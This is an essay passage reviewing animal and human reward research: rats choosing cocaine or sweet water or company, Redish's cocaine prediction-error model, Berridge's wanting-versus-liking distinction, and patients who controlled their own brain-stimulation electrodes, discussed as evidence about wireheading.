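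### Cocaine or sweet water

Rats choose whether to take cocaine without knowing that it is illegal, addictive or said to feel wonderful. In *Intense Sweetness Surpasses Cocaine Reward*, Lenoir, Serre and colleagues (2007) let rats choose between two levers eight times a day. One lever delivered cocaine into a vein, and the other gave 20 seconds' access to water sweetened with calorie-free saccharin. The rats tried each lever twice before choosing.

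On the first day the rats had no preference between the two levers. When only the cocaine lever delivered anything, they took until day 11 to prefer it reliably, as one would expect if their values change only with experience. When both levers worked, they preferred sweet water from the second day, and 94 per cent of them eventually did.

Twenty-four of the rats had already learned to prefer the cocaine lever to one that delivered nothing, but they switched when the second lever began to give sweet water. The others still preferred sweet water when the cocaine dose was made six times larger, not far below the level that causes convulsions. Eleven rats had cocaine as their only option for six hours a day over three weeks, and their daily intake rose from about 7 milligrams to 26. They also switched to sweet water when it became available.

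A first dose may therefore raise cocaine's value without raising it above everything else. Byrnes's account allows for this, since his learner compares plans. The rats' choices are harder to explain if reward is the size of the dopamine surge. According to Oxford University Press, intravenous cocaine produces a larger surge than food or sweet water, so a rat that maximised the surge should have chosen cocaine.

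Serge Ahmed, whose group ran these experiments, looked for an explanation in the timing. Dopamine can take up to 60 seconds to peak after an infusion of cocaine, compared with about 2 seconds after food. In 2021 his group made rats wait after choosing. The share that chose cocaine rose from 20 per cent without a wait to a majority with a 60-second wait.

The standard discounted sum cannot explain this switch if the wait follows either choice. If, to use invented figures, cocaine is worth 20 and arrives after 60 seconds, while sweet water is worth 10 and arrives after 2, then with γ at 0.98 per second the cocaine is worth about 6 at the moment of choice and the water 9.6, so the rat takes the water. An extra minute multiplies both values by about 0.3, so the water still ranks higher. Ainslie argued that people and animals discount differently, roughly by dividing a reward by 1 + kt, where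 t is the delay and k measures impatience. With k at 0.1, the water is ahead by 8.3 to 2.9 without the extra minute, but cocaine is ahead by 1.5 to 1.4 with it. So the rats may still have been choosing by reward, but not by maximising the sum that reinforcement learning textbooks use.

### Working hard for the less preferred reward

Researchers often measure how much an animal values something by how hard it will work to get it. Cantin and colleagues required three more lever presses for each reward than for the last and recorded when their 29 rats gave up. The rats went on about twice as long for cocaine as for sweet water. But when the same rats could choose between the two, 24 of them preferred the water.

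Cocaine is a stimulant, and doses taken in quick succession build up in the body, so the rats may have pressed harder partly because the drug made them more active. The researchers tested this on other rats by adding a ten-minute break after each reward, long enough for the stimulation to wear off. These rats gave up at about the same point for both rewards. They still preferred sweet water in a direct choice, so stimulation explains only part of the difference between the two measures.

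In another test, 12 rats that had each taken nearly 1,300 doses of cocaine could press both levers, but neither delivered anything. With no fresh cocaine to stimulate them, they pressed the sweet-water lever more, especially in the first three minutes. Effort is evidence of value only if the reward doesn't also affect the ability or urge to work for it. This also applies to people who go to great lengths for stimulants.

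The rats' preference for sweet water disappeared when the water required about eight times as many presses as cocaine. When it required 16 times as many, 10 of 11 rats chose cocaine. Making the water less sweet also weakened the preference, and at the lowest concentration the rats valued the water and cocaine about equally.

Of the 184 rats the laboratory tested over five years, 16 (8.7 per cent) preferred cocaine even when both rewards took the same effort to get. The share stayed below 15 per cent among the rats that had taken the most cocaine. Three of the 16 still chose cocaine when they were hungry and the alternative was real sugar. Cantin and colleagues note that these figures are close to the share of human users who become addicted. They suggest that most people and rats are resilient, but admit that most human users may not have taken enough cocaine to become addicted.

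Other experiments gave very different results. In *Large-scale characterization of cocaine addiction-like behaviors*, only about 20 per cent of 567 rats counted as resilient, but the researchers classified them by how much cocaine they took, not by whether they preferred it to something else. Rhesus monkeys in a 1978 experiment chose cocaine over food almost every time for eight days, although they had no other food. They lost 6 to 10 per cent of their weight, according to *Preclinical Determinants of Drug Choice under Concurrent Schedules of Drug Self-Administration*. *Assessing behavioral reallocation after acute environmental manipulations* argues that rats have a strong drive for non-drug rewards, but that changing the terms of the choice can offset it. Neither the sweet-water experiments nor the monkey experiment measured how much cocaine is worth in general.

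### Drugs or company

Rats can also prefer another rat's company to a drug. Marco Venniro and colleagues at the US National Institute on Drug Abuse trained rats to press one lever for a drug and another to open a door to a companion. The institute's *Rats Prefer Social Interaction to Heroin or Methamphetamine* (2019) reports that the rats chose the companion more than 90 per cent of the time. This included rats that had taken methamphetamine for many days and behaved in ways that resemble human addiction.

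The choice also affected the rats' later behavior. Rats that had lost access to methamphetamine pressed more for it after 15 and 45 days than on the first day, but rats that had given it up for company did not.

The drugs in these experiments were heroin and methamphetamine. *What does a dollar mean to you?* summarises a later experiment by Venniro's group that found the same with cocaine. Every rat chose company over cocaine every time, unless the researchers delayed the meeting considerably or punished the rat for choosing it. Alcohol seems to be an exception. In *Wistar rats choose alcohol over social interaction in a discrete-choice model*, rats almost always chose alcohol, whether the companion was a cagemate or a stranger.

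A different method gives some idea of how much experience it takes to change such preferences. Rats and mice come to prefer a compartment where they have received cocaine. *Differential Effects of Accumbens Core vs. Shell Lesions* describes how four 15-minute meetings with another rat in a different compartment reversed this preference, even though the cocaine sessions continued. But *Preventive Strength of Dyadic Social Interaction* found that four later cocaine sessions could restore the preference for the cocaine compartment in mice.

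The rat that opens the door gets company for itself, so its choice doesn't show that it would sacrifice pleasure for others. In *Social reward outcompetes drug seeking dopaminergic ensembles to prevent relapse*, rats even worked to have researchers switch on the neurons that company had activated, which suggests that company rewards them directly. The rats' choices are better evidence about a woman who declines cocaine to spend the evening with a friend. She can do so without fearing the drug or thinking it would feel bad, as long as she has learned to value the friend more.

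### Redish's model of a drug that always surprises

Some people do lose interest in friends, food and everything else. In 2004 the neuroscientist David Redish proposed that this happens because cocaine prevents the prediction error from disappearing. A sip of juice stops causing an error once the child fully expects it. Cocaine raises dopamine directly, so in Redish's model it adds an amount D to the error, however well the user has predicted the reward:

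δ = max(r + γV(s′) − V(s) + D, D)

"Max" means that δ takes the larger of the two values, so it never falls below D after a dose. Suppose the reward r is 10, D is 4, the learning rate α is 0.5, and nothing follows the dose.

1. On the first dose, δ = 10 − 0 + 4 = 14, and cocaine's value rises from 0 to 7.
2. On the second, δ = 10 − 7 + 4 = 7, and the value rises to 10.5.
3. On the third, the first expression gives 10 − 10.5 + 4 = 3.5. This is less than D, so δ is 4 and the value rises to 12.5.
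4. Every later dose brings another error of 4 and adds 2 to the value. It reaches 46.5 after 20 doses and 206.5 after 100.

In the model, the value of juice with the same reward would settle at 10. The value of cocaine eventually exceeds that of anything else, even though each dose is no better than the first. This is a much stronger form of Byrnes's "after", since the learner corrects an estimate that was too low and then goes on to overestimate the drug without limit.

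The model implies that an animal that takes enough cocaine should come to prefer it. But the 12 rats that had taken nearly 1,300 doses still chose cocaine only about 10 per cent of the time.

Redish's model also makes the unusual prediction that blocking should not occur with cocaine. In blocking, an animal that has already learned that a tone predicts food learns little about a light that is later presented with the tone, because the food causes no prediction error. In the model, cocaine always causes a prediction error, so an animal given cocaine instead of food should learn about the light. Panlilio, Thorndike and Schindler (2007), in *Blocking of conditioning to a cocaine-paired stimulus*, tested this in rats and found that blocking did occur with cocaine.

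In *Learning that a cocaine reward is smaller than expected*, Marks, Kearns and colleagues (2010) trained rats on two levers that each gave a large dose of cocaine, then sharply reduced the dose on one. In the model, even a dose smaller than expected should make its lever more valuable, but the rats came to choose that lever less, as an ordinary learner would.

Studies of people do not support a permanently enlarged error either, though they test it less directly. Rutgers' *Amid Cocaine Addiction, the Brain Struggles* describes scans of people's brains as they played simple games for money. Cocaine users, who had used the drug for an average of 18 years, showed weaker error signals than non-users when a reward unexpectedly arrived or failed to arrive. The errors concerned money, not cocaine, and a single scan cannot show whether the drug weakened the signals or people with weaker signals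 were more likely to become addicted.

Redish's model probably fails as a general account of how cocaine affects value. The ordinary update rule fits the test results better, and Byrnes's prediction that a first dose can change a person's choices requires only that rule.

### Wanting without liking

The psychologist Kent Berridge explains the growing pull of drugs differently. He separates "wanting", how strongly something attracts an animal, from "liking", the pleasure the animal gets from it. Berridge measured liking by rats' facial expressions. Rats lick their lips at sweet tastes and gape at bitter ones. Rats that have lost nearly all their dopamine don't seek out food and will starve unless fed, but they still lick their lips at sugar. He concluded that dopamine matters much more for wanting than for liking.

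Berridge and Terry Robinson proposed in 1993 that repeated drug use makes the wanting system oversensitive, particularly to cues that accompany the drug. Users may then want a drug more and more while enjoying it the same amount or less.

In *Repeated Cocaine Exposure Facilitates the Expression of Incentive Motivation*, rats learned to associate a signal with an ordinary reward. The researchers then gave some of them cocaine for a time and stopped. The signal later made these rats press a lever more, but it had no clear effect on rats given injections without cocaine. The experiment showed that the signal motivated the cocaine-treated rats more, but not whether they enjoyed the reward more. *Evidence for Habitual and Goal-Directed Behavior Following Devaluation of Cocaine* mentions studies in which people who used cocaine rated their craving for it higher than the "rush" or "high", although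 other studies did not find this.

If Berridge is right, a person's return to cocaine after the first dose is poor evidence for hedonism. A hedonist has as much trouble explaining a user who takes the drug expecting little pleasure as a woman who declines it expecting a great deal. The hedonist can say that the craving is unpleasant and the user wants to end it. That is plausible in withdrawal, but less so for someone who feels fine until she passes the house where she used to buy the drug.

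### Electrodes in rats

In 1954 James Olds and Peter Milner described rats that pressed a lever to send an electric current into their own brains. Some pressed it hundreds of times an hour when the electrode was in a suitable place. They received no food, drink or company for it, so this is about as close to wireheading as an animal can come.

A rat has no reason to press for brain stimulation before it has felt it, but afterwards it may do little else. In a later experiment, rats with electrodes in the hypothalamus could press for food or for stimulation during the one hour a day when food was available, and some neglected the food to the point of starvation. Byrnes and Turner predict this pattern for a shortcut to reward. We can't learn from rats whether an animal that understood the stimulation in advance would refuse it, because no rat could understand it.

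The rats' pressing also doesn't show that the current felt good. Olds thought he had found pleasure centres in the brain, but Berridge distinguishes wanting from liking, and the current may have made the rats want to press without giving them much pleasure.

### Patients who controlled the current

Starting in the 1950s, Robert Heath, a psychiatrist at Tulane University in New Orleans, put electrodes into patients' brains. In 1963 he described two men who carried a device with three buttons, each of which stimulated a different place in the brain. One man, who had narcolepsy, often pressed a button that made him feel as if he were approaching an orgasm. He said he kept pressing to reach it, but he never did. The other man, who had epilepsy, most often pressed a button that made him irritable, although he found another one more pleasant. The button irritated him because it brought him close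 to a memory he could not quite recall, and he kept trying to recall it.

The second man seems to have pressed for the memory rather than the feeling, which suggests that the number of presses is not a reliable measure of pleasure. A third patient, whom Heath and a colleague described in 1972, pressed up to 1,500 times in a three-hour session and protested when the staff disconnected him. Heath was trying to change the man's homosexuality, which would be reason enough to distrust Heath's interpretation of what the patient wanted.

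Nautilus' *Can You Overdose on Happiness?* retells a case from 1986 in which a woman received an electrode in the thalamus, a relay deep in the brain, to relieve chronic pain. She could adjust the current herself and found that a high setting felt erotic. Over the next two years she spent whole days pressing the button. She stopped washing properly, developed an irregular heartbeat and had an open sore on the finger she used. She lost interest in her husband and children, and her family eventually pushed her to get help.

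Of the people in this evidence, she comes closest to accepting bliss at others' expense, but nobody offered her that bargain. She agreed to an electrode for her pain, and by the time her family was suffering for her pleasure, the current could well have changed what she cared about. She might well have refused if her surgeon had described those two years beforehand. So although her case is good evidence that a person can fall into wireheading, it isn't evidence that she would have chosen it.

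"How Happy Is Too Happy?", a 2012 article by the Tübingen neurologist Matthis Synofzik and two colleagues, describes a patient who behaved quite differently. He was 33 and had electrodes in the nucleus accumbens, part of the brain's reward system, to treat severe obsessive-compulsive disorder and anxiety. After a battery change, Synofzik tried several voltages and asked him to rate his feelings from 1 to 10.

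| Voltage | Happiness | Anxiety |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 8 |
| 2 | 3 | 6 |
| 4 | 10 | none |
| 5 | "fantastic but a bit too much" | 7 |

They agreed on 3 volts, which left him near normal on both scales and conserved the battery. The next day he asked for a higher setting because he wanted to be a "little happier" in the coming weeks. Synofzik refused. The patient accepted this but later stopped coming to his appointments.

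The patient's doctor controlled the device and had his own reasons for a moderate setting, so the patient's agreement to 3 volts doesn't show that he refused the bliss he had just felt. When he did ask for a change, he asked to be happier, but only a little, and not for the 10 he had felt at 4 volts. He therefore doesn't fit the picture of a man who will do anything for the strongest signal. His dislike of 5 volts isn't evidence against hedonism, because that setting made him anxious.

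The woman with the sore finger refutes the claim that nobody would wirehead, but her case doesn't show how common such behaviour is. Doctors publish the cases that surprise them, so patients who tried a high setting and lost interest may never have appeared in a journal. The patients in published cases were also in pain or severely anxious, so the current may have brought them relief more than pleasure.

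Specialists disagree about what would happen if more people had such electrodes. Helen Mayberg, a neurologist who treats depression by stimulating a different area, told Nautilus that patients with electrodes in the reward system would demand more and more current. Thomas Schläpfer, a psychiatrist who stimulates a pathway in that system, said he had never seen his patients become abnormally elated. When the settings were too high, the worst they felt was a tingling, as if they had drunk too much coffee.

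*Effects of Deep Brain Stimulation on the Lived Experience of Obsessive-Compulsive Disorder* describes interviews with 18 patients, seven of whom had felt unusually elated for about two days after a change in their stimulation settings. Most enjoyed it and wished it had lasted longer, though two also found their high spirits a bit too much. They wished for more after they had felt the elation, and nobody had asked them beforehand whether they would want it.
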